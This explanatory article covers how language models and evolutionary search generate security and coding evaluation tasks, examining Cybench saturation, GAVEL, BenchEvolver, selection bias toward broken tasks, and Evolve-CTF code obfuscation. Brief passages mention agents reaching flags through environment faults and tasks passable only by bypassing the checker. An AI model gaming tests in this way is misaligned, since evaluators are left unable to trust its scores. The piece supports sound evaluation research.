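# Evolving security evaluation tasks with language models, and whether the tasks still reflect real vulnerabilities

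## What a security evaluation task is, and how a language model can evolve one

A security evaluation measures how well an AI system can perform computer security tasks, such as finding a weakness in a program or using that weakness to reach data it has no right to access. The AI system works as an agent, a language model with access to tools such as a command line, and the evaluators count how many tasks it completes. A fixed set of tasks is called a benchmark. Many benchmarks borrow their tasks from capture-the-flag (CTF) contests, in which human teams compete to break deliberately vulnerable programs and systems. Each challenge hides a secret string, called the flag, and producing the flag solves the challenge.

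Models now solve these tasks faster than human experts can write new ones, so researchers have begun using language models to write them. One method is evolutionary search, in which a language model alters existing tasks, a series of checks removes the broken ones, and the best of the remaining tasks are used to create the next round. It is still unclear what these tasks measure, since a task can pass every check and still have little in common with the weaknesses that attackers find in real software.

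### The parts of a task

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) contains 40 challenges from four professional-level capture-the-flag (CTF) competitions, each with a description, starter files and an evaluator. The description states the goal. The starter files contain the thing to break, or point to a server that runs it. The evaluator compares the agent's answer with the real flag and awards one point or none. Zhang and colleagues also added a solution script to every task, which repeats the steps of a correct solution as far as possible and prints the flag at the end. The agent doesn't need this script, which is there to show that the task has an answer.

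A harmless puzzle named Dynastic has all of these parts. It comes from the 2024 contest by the company HackTheBox that supplied 17 of Cybench's tasks. A solver posted it with a full solution on CTFtime, a website about CTF contests. The description is a story about a prisoner who needs a passcode and finds cryptic letters on the wall. The player downloads two files, a short program that scrambles text and some text that it has scrambled.

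The scrambling program is the vulnerable target. It moves each letter forward in the alphabet by its position in the message, counting from zero, so the first letter stays the same, the second moves by one and the third by two. This is the sixteenth-century Trithemius cipher. It has no key, so anyone who knows the method can reverse it. The scrambled text begins with DJF, which decodes to DID. The full message, a remark about the cipher, is the flag, and the success check compares answers with it. The posted solution serves as the reference solution.

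Other tasks take their target from real software. Yan explains in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* that every publicly disclosed bug gets an identifier in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue, along with a severity score from 0 to 10 and a weakness category, usually taken from the standard list, CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration). A CVE entry describes one flaw in one product, whereas a CWE entry describes a type of mistake, such as a faulty password check, that thousands of products may share. Some CTF challenges, including a few in Cybench, contain real CVEs, so puzzles and real flaws overlap.

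### Why researchers want new tasks

In 2024 Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on Cybench, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5% of the tasks without hints. No model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes, and the hardest task had taken 24 hours and 54 minutes. In April 2026 Anthropic reported, in the technical document accompanying Claude Mythos Preview, that the model had solved all 35 of the Cybench tasks it was tested on in each of ten trials. Anthropic had left out the other five tasks because of infrastructure constraints. The company concluded that Cybench was "no longer sufficiently informative" about the strongest models.

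These two scores are not strictly comparable. The 2024 agents had 15 steps per task, and in a joint US and UK government test that year, a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 26.5%, partly because it was allowed 100 steps. Tight limits can still produce low scores on Cybench. *CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) tested the later Anthropic model Claude Opus 5.5 on the smaller subtasks into which Cybench divides its challenges, allowing one attempt and five steps, and found that it solved only 29.2% of them. But under the conditions in which models perform best, the benchmark is saturated.

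This makes it hard to compare models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports sceptics' argument that Mythos Preview could not be so exceptional if OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was on par with it on a range of cyber benchmarks. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, both models were by then scoring near 100% on tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that evaluates new models. Two models near the maximum would have similar scores whether they were equally capable or one was far stronger.

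Experts can respond by building harder tasks, as AISI has done with its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent must break into and move through. Its latest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company with sensitive research and took five months to design, build and secure. In December 2026, Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that two OpenAI models had beaten it (*UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, 2026). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. It adds that the range contained no deliberately planted route for them to find.

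*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the test in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and the network had no human defenders, so the result does not show what a member of the public could do against a guarded company. Still, it shows how quickly a hand-built test can become too easy. The UK's AI minister said that nobody had expected a solution until the following year, according to *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (Geo News, 2026).

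AISI's measurements make the timing less surprising. In February 2026, the institute estimated that the cyber "time horizon" of leading models was doubling every 4.7 months, Help Net Security reported. The time horizon is the length of the tasks, in hours of human expert work, that a model can complete with a given reliability, here 80%. At that pace, the horizon would double about once while a team spent five months building a new range. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since beaten the trend. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a similar finding from Stanford's AI Index, that evaluations "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months."

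Some expert-built tests are still difficult for language models. The testing company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware with no planted vulnerabilities. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 39% of the hard ones and none at the "Elite" level. Hand-built tests are limited more by the effort of replacing them than by how hard experts can make them.

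Tasks also become less useful once they are published. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes contamination as the appearance of benchmark examples in a model's training data, either directly or as paraphrases, translations and discussions. One route is through solution write-ups that preserve the structure of a problem. For example, Dynastic's story, files, solution and flag are all on one public page, so a model that has trained on the page might give the flag from memory.

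How much this inflates security scores is unclear. Zhang and colleagues cite a suggestive result from another benchmark, the NYU CTF Dataset. Claude 3 beat the median human score on the 2022 finals of a student contest but scored nothing on the 2023 finals, which took place after its training data ended. *AICrypto* (2025), a benchmark of cryptography tasks, reports evidence to the contrary. Official solutions were online for 85 of its 150 CTF challenges, and models tended to do worse on those than on the other 65. But the two groups contain different challenges, and if organisers publish solutions mainly for the difficult ones, that difficulty could hide an advantage from memory.

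A more recent pair of scores is similarly ambiguous. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known vulnerabilities, and 39.0% on a version that OpenAI had rebuilt from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. Memory may explain part of the gap, but the newer vulnerabilities may also be harder. Either way, the new material made it possible to distinguish between models again on a test that had reached its maximum score. Researchers hope generated tasks can do the same without waiting for new vulnerabilities or paying experts for months of work.

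### How evolutionary search works

Evolutionary search is a way of finding good designs when nobody knows how to write one down directly. For evaluation tasks it goes as follows:

1. Researchers choose seeds, which are existing tasks that already work.
2. A language model makes a change to a seed. The change is a mutation, and the altered task is a candidate.
3. Automatic checks discard candidates that do not run or that have no working solution.
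4. The system gives each remaining candidate a score, its fitness, and keeps the best. The fitness might be the share of a chosen set of models that fail the task. These are the target models.
5. The survivors take the place of the seeds, and the process starts again. One round of proposing, checking and selecting is a generation.

Computer scientists have evolved programs in this way since the 1980s. The weak point was mutation, because a random edit usually breaks a program. A language model trained on a lot of code can propose edits that make sense. In *Evolution through Large Models* (2023), Lehman and colleagues trained a model on changes that programmers had made to public code, along with the programmers' notes on each change, and used it to mutate Python programs.

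Todd, Piette and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to board games in *GAVEL*. They used Ludii, a language that expresses the rules of a game as a short program, and trained an open code model on 574 existing games by cutting out a piece of the rules and having the model fill the gap. Another 14 games, which the model had never seen, served as seeds. If the model had trained on them, it might have restored the missing piece exactly and left the game unchanged.

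In each generation GAVEL picked three games and made three mutations of each. The checks ran from cheap to expensive. A game that did not compile scored −3, and one that compiled but was unplayable scored −2. Next, two players who moved at random played the game 100 times. If one of them won far more often than the other, or if most positions left no choice of move, the game scored −1. Only the remaining games went on to ten matches between stronger automatic players, and from these and a set of matches against a random player came six measures between 0 and 1, including how balanced the game was and how often skill beat chance. The fitness was their harmonic mean:

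f = 6 / (1/m₁ + 1/m₂ + … + 1/m₆)

A single low value sharply reduces a harmonic mean. Five measures of 0.9 and one of 0.01 have an ordinary average of about 0.75 but a harmonic mean of about 0.06, so high scores on the other measures could not make up for a game being extremely one-sided.

If only the top scorers survive, the population soon consists of near-copies of one design. GAVEL therefore sorted games by their features into a grid of 1,600 cells, and each new game competed only with the current occupant of its cell. After 500 generations, one run had produced 185 new variants, of which 130 were playable and met the minimum criteria. Experts who tried the promising ones singled out a cross between Go and an existing game about making rows of pieces.

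Todd and colleagues also measured how much selection contributed by having the same model make the same number of mutations, 4,500, directly from the seeds, without building on survivors. This filled 89 cells with playable games on average, against about 118 for the full system. So selection helped, but mutation alone filled about three quarters as many cells. If a paper reports only the output of its full loop, readers can't tell how much selection added.

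Before GAVEL, other groups had used language models to evolve programming puzzles, which are close to evaluation tasks. BenchEvolver later ran a complete loop of this kind on coding tasks.

### Methods that resemble task evolution

Researchers use the word "evolve" loosely, and three other activities can look much like evolving a task. Dynastic is simple enough to show the differences. To evolve the task itself, a system would have a model propose variants of the puzzle, keep the ones that the target models fail, and then mutate those.

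Evolving the agent means leaving the task unchanged, varying the solver's instructions or tools, for example, and keeping the versions that capture more flags. This loop of mutation and selection may look the same as the one for evolving tasks, but it produces a better solver and does not test whether the tasks are good.

A program can also alter a task by fixed rules. It might rename everything in the Dynastic file or add lines that have no effect. The correct answer stays the same, so a drop in a model's score suggests that the model had relied on superficial features of the task. Candidates don't compete with each other, and the results of one alteration need not affect the next.

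Writing a task once and repairing it is probably the method easiest to confuse with evolution, because it also runs in a loop. A model drafts a task, runs the reference solution, reads the error message, corrects the draft and tries again. A paper may count many iterations of this loop, but they all repair a single candidate. The loop stops as soon as the task works, whereas an evolutionary system would then start searching for a harder one.

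### Validity and drift

A task is valid if it is solvable, its description is correct, and an agent can pass only by solving it as intended. Published tasks are often invalid. Zhang and colleagues found that many CTF challenges in circulation would not build or had no working solution, so they wrote solution scripts and had a system run each one automatically when they added a task. They also inspected the agents' runs by hand, since an agent can sometimes reach a flag through a fault in the test environment. Success checks can also mark correct answers as failures, as Anthropic found in its grading of Cybench.

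Construct validity is how well a test score reflects the ability that the test's makers say it measures. Reference solutions cannot establish it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the limits of CTF challenges in this respect. Contestants have to finish them within days, the code runs to a few files where a real system may have thousands, and the flaws are deliberate, whereas flaws in ordinary software are usually accidental. Larger tests have the same problem to a lesser degree. In April 2026, AISI wrote that its ranges differed from real environments in ways that made them easier targets.

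Dynastic shows that a task can be valid and still be a very poor model of a vulnerability. Its files are complete, its answer is unique and a published solution reaches it. The puzzle could be filed under CWE's category for weak encryption, but in working software someone would first have to notice the weak cipher among all the other code, work out what it protects and find a way to reach the data. In Dynastic, the solver gets the cipher and the secret message together, with no other code to search. A high score on a hundred such puzzles would be good evidence of skill with classical ciphers, but weak evidence of skill at breaking into real systems.

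Drift is the growing difference between generated tasks and the vulnerabilities found in real software. It could plausibly arise if fitness is the rate at which target models fail. A task with a subtle, realistic flaw and a task with a contrived one can then earn the same score, so selection doesn't favor the realistic one. Each generation starts from the tasks selected from the previous one, so small departures from real vulnerabilities can add up.

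Something like this happened in GAVEL on a small scale. The model would add dice to a game's equipment without adding any rule that used them, and the dice could stay because the checks could not detect unused parts. Todd and colleagues warn that passing their measures is "far from *sufficient* evidence" that a game is interesting, and they relied on people to pick out the good ones. Only experiments can show whether evolved security tasks drift in a similar way. The result depends partly on the seeds, since puzzles like Dynastic are very different from real software even before the first mutation.

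## BenchEvolver, a complete evolutionary loop for coding tasks

BenchEvolver evolves competition and scientific programming problems, not security tasks. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and Tsinghua University released it in June 2026. It is useful for understanding security evaluations because Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) documented the whole loop, including the pseudocode and stopping rules, and tested the effect of removing parts of it.

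The seeds came from two benchmarks. LiveCodeBench collects programming contest problems, in which a program must read an input and print the right output. SciCode asks for functions used in scientific research, such as a routine that simulates a pendulum. Leading models were passing more than 90% of LiveCodeBench problems on average, so, like Cybench, it had become uninformative.

### Writing the solution first

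Each task has a statement, a reference solution, hidden tests and a harness, which is the program that runs a submission against the tests. BenchEvolver makes a harder task by writing the solution before the statement, because a statement written first may turn out to be ambiguous or to have no correct answer. A language model, the Proposer, rewrites an existing reference solution into a program that does something harder, so that the old algorithm is no longer enough. It then writes a statement describing what the new program does, along with some test inputs. The system runs the new program on those inputs and records its outputs as the correct answers. By default, a contest problem gets 18 generated inputs: five small, five medium, five large and three meant to strain slow programs.

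One of the published seeds, Copy Arrays, gives the solver a list of numbers and a lower and upper bound for each position. The solver must count the lists that stay within the bounds and have the same differences between neighboring numbers as the original. Every such list adds the same constant to each number in the original. If the original is 1, 2, 3, 4 and the bounds are 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5, the constant can be 0 or 1, so the answer is 2. In general, each position's bounds allow a range of constants, and the solver only has to count the constants that fall in every range.

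The evolved version replaces subtraction with XOR, which compares two numbers in binary and gives a 1 wherever their digits differ. One unknown number, x, still determines the whole list, but its permitted values now have gaps between them. For example, x XOR 1 lies between 1 and 2 if x is 0 or 3, but not if x is 1 or 2. The solver therefore needs a new algorithm that works through the binary digits. On their project page, Wu and colleagues report that models solved the seed in all eight attempts and the evolved problem in four out of eight.

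Starting from the solution guarantees that at least one program passes the tests, but the guarantee is circular because the tests' expected outputs come from that same reference solution. If the Proposer makes a mistake in the program or describes it wrongly, the task will still run, but a solver who follows the statement correctly will fail.

### Checking that the parts agree

To catch such mistakes in contest problems, BenchEvolver compares the reference solution with two other sources of answers, both derived from the statement alone. One is a brute-force solver, which tries every possibility and is slow but easier to get right. The other is a language model that reads the statement and works out the outputs for the public examples. The candidate passes if all three agree. Otherwise, the system tries to repair the brute-force solver, the reference solution or the statement, and it rejects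 the candidate after three repairs without agreement. These repairs all happen within one iteration of the larger search. The brute-force solver also runs on the hidden tests, except those too large for it to finish.

Brute force does not suit SciCode, where the right answer often depends on scientific conventions. Instead, a model tries three times to solve the new task from its statement, and the best attempt must pass at least half of the tests. If it does not, the system treats the statement as incomplete and rewrites it. Wu and colleagues intended this fairly lenient check to find gaps in the statement, not to certify the science, and they acknowledge that a model checking its own work may repeat its numerical mistakes.

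### Measuring difficulty and accepting a task

Candidates that pass the checks go to the target models. Wu and colleagues used a lightweight pair, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash, and a frontier pair, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro. They left Claude models out of the target group because these did slightly worse on both benchmarks, and the search might have ended up exploiting weaknesses peculiar to Claude. An attempt counts as a success only if the program passes every hidden test. The pass rate is

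a = (1 / JK) × Σⱼ Σₖ Vⱼₖ

where J is the number of models, K is the number of attempts per model, and Vⱼₖ is 1 if attempt k by model j succeeds and 0 if it fails.

With two models and four attempts each, JK is 8. If one model succeeds three times and the other once, the pass rate is a = (3 + 1) / 8 = 0.5. The XOR problem had this pass rate, while its seed had a pass rate of 1.

Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of a task's pass rate. If the attempts were independent, a task with a true pass rate of 0.8 would score 0.5 or less about 6% of the time. Because the search can try ten candidates per seed, it is more likely to accept a task that is easier than its score suggests.

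BenchEvolver converts the pass rate into a difficulty level, with lower pass rates giving higher levels. Seeds start at level 1 or 2. A candidate must be at least one level above its seed and no lower than its parent. A language model judge can still reject it if the difficulty is artificial, for example because the wording is misleading or the task is nearly a copy of an earlier one.

The system then records the outcome in memory. Each seed has a local memory of accepted and rejected changes, with the reasons for rejection, the pass rates and the errors that the target models made. The Proposer gets a summary of this local memory before its next attempt. A global memory lists the ideas that have worked on other seeds, and a candidate that reuses one of them needs a larger gain in difficulty to be accepted.

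Each seed gets at most 10 iterations. The search on a seed ends early after four iterations in a row without an accepted task, after three accepted tasks in total, or when an accepted task reaches level 5. The latest accepted task becomes the next parent. In one seed, for instance, the solver must find the largest value that occurs exactly once in a list. In its first descendant, the solver must do the same for many stretches of the list, and in the second, for paths through a tree-shaped network.

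Each task is therefore at most three accepted changes away from its seed. Unlike GAVEL, the board-game system, BenchEvolver follows a single line of descent from each seed. Tasks from different seeds affect each other only through the global memory.

### How many seeds evolved, and how much harder they became

Wu and colleagues tested the system on 65 LiveCodeBench seeds with the lightweight target models. They also ran two reduced versions, one that wrote the statement first and one that made independent changes without memory. They used the frontier targets in a smaller run of 30 seeds. The table gives the number of seeds that produced at least one accepted task, and the share of accepted tasks that a separate language model later judged valid.

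| Version | Model writing the tasks | Easy seeds | Medium seeds | Hard seeds | Judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement first | GPT-5.4-mini | 12 of 22 | 11 of 23 | 6 of 20 | 79.3% |
| No memory | GPT-5.4-mini | 13 of 22 | 15 of 23 | 9 of 20 | 86.2% |
| Full system | GPT-5.4-mini | 17 of 22 | 16 of 23 | 12 of 20 | 97.7% |
| Full system | Gemini-3-Flash | 18 of 22 | 14 of 23 | 16 of 20 | 89.9% |
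| Full system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 of 22 | 15 of 23 | 7 of 20 | 93.4% |
| Full system, frontier targets | Gemini-3.1-Pro | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 96.7% |

With GPT-5.4-mini as the writer, the full system evolved 45 of the 65 seeds, compared with 29 when the statement came first. When the model started again from the seed on each attempt, without memory, it evolved 37, about four fifths as many as the full system. So memory and accumulated changes help, but, as with GAVEL's board games, repeated attempts from the seed also work well without them.

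The 97.7% validity figure is the highest of the four runs with the full system. The model also matters a great deal on SciCode, where Gemini-3-Flash evolved 26 of 27 seeds and Claude Sonnet 4.6 evolved only 8. The judge rated between 88.9% and 98.2% of the SciCode tasks as valid.

Wu and colleagues then used the system to build a benchmark, LiveCodeBench-Plus. They evolved 35 tasks from 23 medium LiveCodeBench problems and 55 from 43 hard ones, using seed problems that the target models could already solve reliably. Eight models each attempted every seed and new task four times. The average pass rate fell from 96.5% on the seeds to 69.6% on the new tasks in the medium group, and from 87.0% to 45.7% in the hard group.

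Pass rates also fell for models other than the targets. GPT-5.5, which had no part in selecting the tasks, dropped from 97.1% to 62.3% in the hard group. Gemini-3.1-Pro, which had written the hard tasks, dropped from 96.5% to 56.8%. A model can apparently build a problem around an algorithm but often fail to find that algorithm when given only the problem.

Of the 90 evolved tasks, 64 went into the benchmark. Each had to pass a human check for correctness, receive a quality rating of at least 3 out of 5 from the reviewers, and have a combined pass rate between 0.05 and 0.75 across the eight models. Wu and colleagues added 27 difficult original tasks that met the same upper limit, for a total of 91. Scores ranged from 27.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 62.6% for GPT-5.5. The scores are low partly because the filter removed every problem that the same eight models had solved more than 75% of the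 time, so the spread between models is more informative.

In a separate blind review, six competitive programming experts rated 207 evolved problems from 72 seeds, without knowing which problems were the originals or which model had written the others. Average difficulty, on a scale of 1 to 5, rose from 1.83 for the seeds to 3.21 for the evolved problems. Novelty rose from 2.21 to 3.10. Clarity also rose slightly, from 4.45 to 4.83, which suggests that the evolved problems weren't hard because of confusing statements. The experts' median estimate of the problems' difficulty rating on the contest site Codeforces rose from 1125 to 2100.

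Wu and colleagues also trained a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, on problems that it had evolved itself. They tested it on the hard part of the newest LiveCodeBench set, which they kept out of training. Its score rose from 40.0% to 45.1% after training on the original problems alone, and to 48.7% after training on the original and evolved problems together. This is modest evidence for construct validity, since training on evolved problems seems to improve performance on problems that people wrote. But the combined training set was larger, with 1,466 problems instead of 880, and each figure comes from the checkpoint that scored best on the test.

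### Why selecting for failure also selects broken tasks

A model can fail a task because the task is too hard or because the answer key is wrong. The pass rate is low in both cases, so a system that keeps the tasks models fail will also keep tasks with wrong answer keys.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model proposes 100 candidate tasks. Five are unsolvable, so the target models fail all of them. The other 95 are valid, and the models fail 19 of those. Selection keeps the 24 tasks that the models failed. Five of these are unsolvable, so the share of unsolvable tasks rises from 5% to about 21%. If an earlier check removes four of the five unsolvable tasks, selection keeps 20 tasks, and only one of them (5%) is unsolvable.

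Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, expresses this as a formula:

error rate after selection = error rate before × (share of broken items that survive / share of all items that survive)

In the invented example without the earlier check, this is 5% × (100% / 24%), or about 21%. This share grows as models improve, because they fail fewer of the valid tasks. If stronger models failed only five of the 95 valid tasks, selection would keep ten tasks, half of them broken, even though the candidates were no worse.

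Guo measured the effect on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose labels have since been rechecked. About 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Among the 1,892 images that all 66 of Guo's main image classifiers got wrong, 61% were mislabelled. From these figures, selecting only the images that every classifier got wrong kept roughly a fifth of the mislabelled images and fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Only 11% of the selected images with a settled label were correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no classifier could name, which is what someone building a hard test would want.

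Tasks for agents have more parts that can break. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) examined 125 command-line tasks that no model had passed legitimately. About a fifth of them, 26 tasks, had a known defect. The reference solution failed in 14, infrastructure caused most of the failures in 8, and 4 could be passed only by bypassing the checker. Another 21 lacked enough evidence to show that they were solvable. The remaining 78 had enough evidence and no known defect, although for 53 of them the evidence included only one successful run of the reference solution.

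Expert screening does not always prevent this. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a benchmark of real software repairs. Three engineers had reviewed each problem before it was included. OpenAI later examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Many of the tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. The audit covered only problems that o3 had trouble with, so this figure is weak evidence of the rate in the whole set.

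Checking the items that remain after filtering can reverse the effect. ImageNet-A is another set of images that a classifier got wrong, but people selected clear pictures for it. In Guo's sample, about 10% of the ImageNet-A labels were wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself.

Selecting tasks that models fail also tends to remove tasks whose tests are too weak to catch wrong answers. Models pass these tasks more often, so the tasks look easy and the system is less likely to keep them. The defects that build up are mainly those that make correct answers fail.

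### BenchEvolver's safeguards and their limits

BenchEvolver checks its candidates before it measures their difficulty, as in the earlier invented example. The order matters because an unsolvable task that got through would have a pass rate of zero. That would end the search on that seed, and the system would record the task as a success.

A candidate also doesn't have to make every attempt fail. Four attempts at the XOR problem succeeded, each by a model working from the statement, so its tests accept an independent solution. LiveCodeBench-Plus requires a pass rate of at least 0.05, which means at least two successes in 32 attempts (four by each of eight models). This rules out tasks that are strictly impossible, but not tasks with a missing detail that models sometimes guess correctly.

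Without such a success, more failures do not show whether a task is hard or flawed. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of long sequences of software requests, includes tasks that 19 models failed on all five attempts. It treats such a result as consistent with either real difficulty or an instruction that omits something the grader checks. BenchEvolver's main loop uses only two target models, so it would have even less evidence.

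The brute-force check could miss errors in the reference solution that appear only on large inputs, because the brute-force solver may never finish those tests. The separate sources of answers may also share mistakes. *GDPevo* (2026), which describes lessons from automatically generating business tasks, warns that this may happen when one agent writes the tasks, answers and graders in the same context. BenchEvolver reduces this risk by hiding the reference solution from the brute-force solver and the model that predicts outputs. But a model that misunderstands a concept may misunderstand it in the same way each time.

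The validity percentages are less reliable than they look because they come from a language model, Claude Opus 4.7. Wu and colleagues state that their appendix also contains validity ratings from the human experts, but it gives results only for clarity, novelty, difficulty and the algorithms involved. The reviewers of LiveCodeBench-Plus did check correctness, but Wu and colleagues report only how many tasks passed the quality and difficulty filters together, so readers cannot compare the reviewers' rejections with the model's ratings.

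Audits elsewhere suggest that models miss a fair number of flaws. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, identified 200 broken tasks among the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of larger software changes. Human engineers identified 249. The reviews differed most on tests that covered too little of the requested feature, which the engineers marked as the main issue more than twice as often.

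Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, reviewed the same 731 tasks. Their engineers left 45 tasks unchanged because the problems raised by a model-based audit turned out not to be real. They also repaired 323 tasks that the audit had not flagged, mostly by changing the files that control grading. They call a task valid if every solution that meets the instructions passes and every other solution fails. To test their corrected instructions, they had a second engineer solve the task from the text alone, without seeing the original or the reference solution. This resembles BenchEvolver's checks from the task statement, except that a person is less likely than a second model to share the first model's blind spots.

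Guo's results show how much a judge's reliability can vary. Two recent models, counted only when they agreed, found 68% of the wrong labels in one group of images but only 7% in the ImageNet-A sample. If BenchEvolver's judge found 68% of the broken tasks and rejected no sound ones, the 2.3% it rejected in the best run would imply that about 3.4% were broken. If it found only 7%, about a third would be broken. Neither figure is an estimate for BenchEvolver, because the detection rates come from images and not programming problems, but they show that the rejection rate is hard to interpret without some measure of how many broken tasks the judge misses.

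The comparison between versions is more reliable, since the same judge rated all their output. The 18-point gap between solution-first and statement-first writing is probably not all due to the judge, though the judge might detect some kinds of error more easily than others. Later systems also rely on model judges. *MetaBench-Harness* (2026), which evolves mathematics problems among other tasks, uses Claude Opus 5 to compare the quality of evolved tasks and their seeds.

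### What a security version would also have to establish

In a contest problem, the statement determines the correct output, and a slow program can calculate it for small inputs. A security task usually asks the solver to make a program do something its author did not intend. A reference solution that captures the flag shows that the task can be solved, but not that the solution depends on the weakness the task is meant to test. A security version of BenchEvolver would have to check this separately. AutoBaxBuilder, which writes security tasks from scratch, does so by running the same exploit on a vulnerable and a repaired version.

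It would also have to show that there is no easier way to the flag. Selecting tasks that the target models fail helps somewhat, because a task looks easy if those models find a shortcut. But if they all miss it, the task looks hard and is kept. A stronger model may later find the shortcut and score well without using the skill the test is meant to measure.

Reliability is also a bigger problem for security tasks. A contest program reads and prints text, whereas a security task may depend on servers and a network that have to work throughout every attempt. In one of the command-line tasks that Lue Chee Lip and colleagues examined, all 18 ordinary attempts ended in infrastructure failures before the agents had done any substantive work. The resulting score was zero, the same as for a task that every model had tried and failed to solve.

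Finally, a security version would have to show that its tasks still resemble real vulnerabilities. BenchEvolver did not face this problem because contest problems are artificial. The experts in the blind review found 19 categories of algorithm in the seeds and 30 in the evolved problems, and 95.6% of the lines of descent introduced at least one category that their seed lacked. This variety is welcome in a programming contest, but a similar spread into new types of weakness in a security benchmark could be drift away from real vulnerabilities. Checking for drift would require comparing the evolved tasks with flaws found in real software.

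## SeCodePLT, Vul-Evol and Evolve-CTF, which alter existing security tasks

One way to limit drift is to restrict what a mutation may change, as three published systems do for security tasks. Evolve-CTF disguises the code of a CTF challenge and leaves the vulnerability unchanged. SeCodePLT rewords tasks and renames parts of their code, then tests whether the original weakness is still there. Vul-Evol has a language model write a more complicated version of a task and tries to preserve only the type of weakness. None of the three runs an evolutionary search, because none picks the hardest tasks and mutates them again.

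The three also test different skills. Evolve-CTF tests whether an agent can exploit weaknesses, and Vul-Evol tests whether a model writes safe code. SeCodePLT tests safe coding too, along with finding and repairing weaknesses.

### Evolve-CTF: the same vulnerability in disguise

*Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues) introduced Evolve-CTF in February 2026. The tool rewrites the source code of a Python challenge so that the program looks different but behaves the same way. This is a form of metamorphic testing, in which a tester changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the result.

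The tool can rename every variable, function and class. It can also insert loops that never run, conditions that are never true, functions that serve no purpose and meaningless comments, or a mixture of all four. The loops and conditions are complicated enough that it takes work to see they have no effect. An external program, PyObfuscator, can make the whole file very hard to read by encrypting its text strings and compressing the code.

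There are six options for the inserted material: nothing, one of the four kinds, or the mixture. Each can come with or without renaming and with or without obfuscation, which gives 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 versions of a challenge, including the original. Honarvar and colleagues call these 24 versions a family.

Evolve-CTF produces the same 24 kinds of version for every challenge and keeps them regardless of difficulty, so despite its name it has no selection loop.

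The tool checks that each version is still solvable by running the challenge's reference solution. The cipher puzzle, Dynastic, shows the limits of this check. All 24 versions use the same cipher, so a script that reverses it can decode the message without reading the program. The script would succeed even if the program had become impossible to understand.

#### Which challenges and models

Honarvar and colleagues began with 18 challenges from Cybench and 20 from InterCode, an older benchmark with many simple CTF challenges. They wanted challenges that models could already solve, because disguising an unsolved challenge would reveal little. In a trial, models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 reliably solved 19 of the InterCode challenges but only 2 of the Cybench ones within 200,000 tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. The researchers then excluded five of the InterCode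 challenges because either their files contained deliberate errors that the tool could not process or their reference solutions were faulty or missing.

Most of the remaining 16 challenges are easy. Three only require running the supplied program, sometimes with input. Ten require a small change to the program or a value the solver can work out from it, and the other three involve decryption.

The main experiment used nine models released between June and December 2025, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. All nine are older than Claude Mythos Preview. Four also ran with a high reasoning setting, making 13 configurations. Each configuration attempted every version of every challenge five times, so each percentage in the table covers 1,040 runs.

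| Inserted material | No other change | Renamed | Obfuscated | Renamed and obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 97.3% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Comments | 97.0% | 96.1% | 28.8% | 27.4% |
| Conditions | 95.1% | 91.0% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Functions | 94.3% | 89.4% | 24.4% | 23.6% |
| Loops | 88.5% | 81.2% | 24.6% | 25.1% |
| All four | 64.0% | 55.7% | 24.7% | 24.2% |

#### What made the challenges harder

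Renaming alone made almost no difference, so the models did not depend on helpful names to understand the code. Mixing all four kinds of insertion lowered the solve rate by 34 percentage points, compared with 17.1 points for the sum of their separate effects, even though the mixture added about as much code as a single kind. With the mixture, the agents had to search the file for the parts that mattered, and their tool calls nearly doubled, from 4,440 on the original challenges to 8,776.

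Obfuscation reduced the solve rate to between 23% and 29%, but these figures overstate how well the models handled unreadable code. Three of the 16 challenges can be solved by running the program without reading its code. Solving only those three would give a score of almost 19%. If the models always solved them, their solve rate on the other 13 was only about 5% to 12%.

Reaching the token limit caused 97.9% of the failures, and submitting wrong flags caused only 1.1%. The transformations therefore seem to have made the challenges more laborious without leading the models to wrong answers. Honarvar and colleagues acknowledge that a higher token limit might turn some failures into successes.

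The same vulnerability can have a solve rate of 98% or 23%, depending on the code around it, so a low solve rate is poor evidence that a generated task contains a subtler vulnerability. In this experiment, the underlying flaws in the harder versions were as simple as before. Those versions tested how well an agent could search through clutter or unpack compressed code, which attackers may also need to do.

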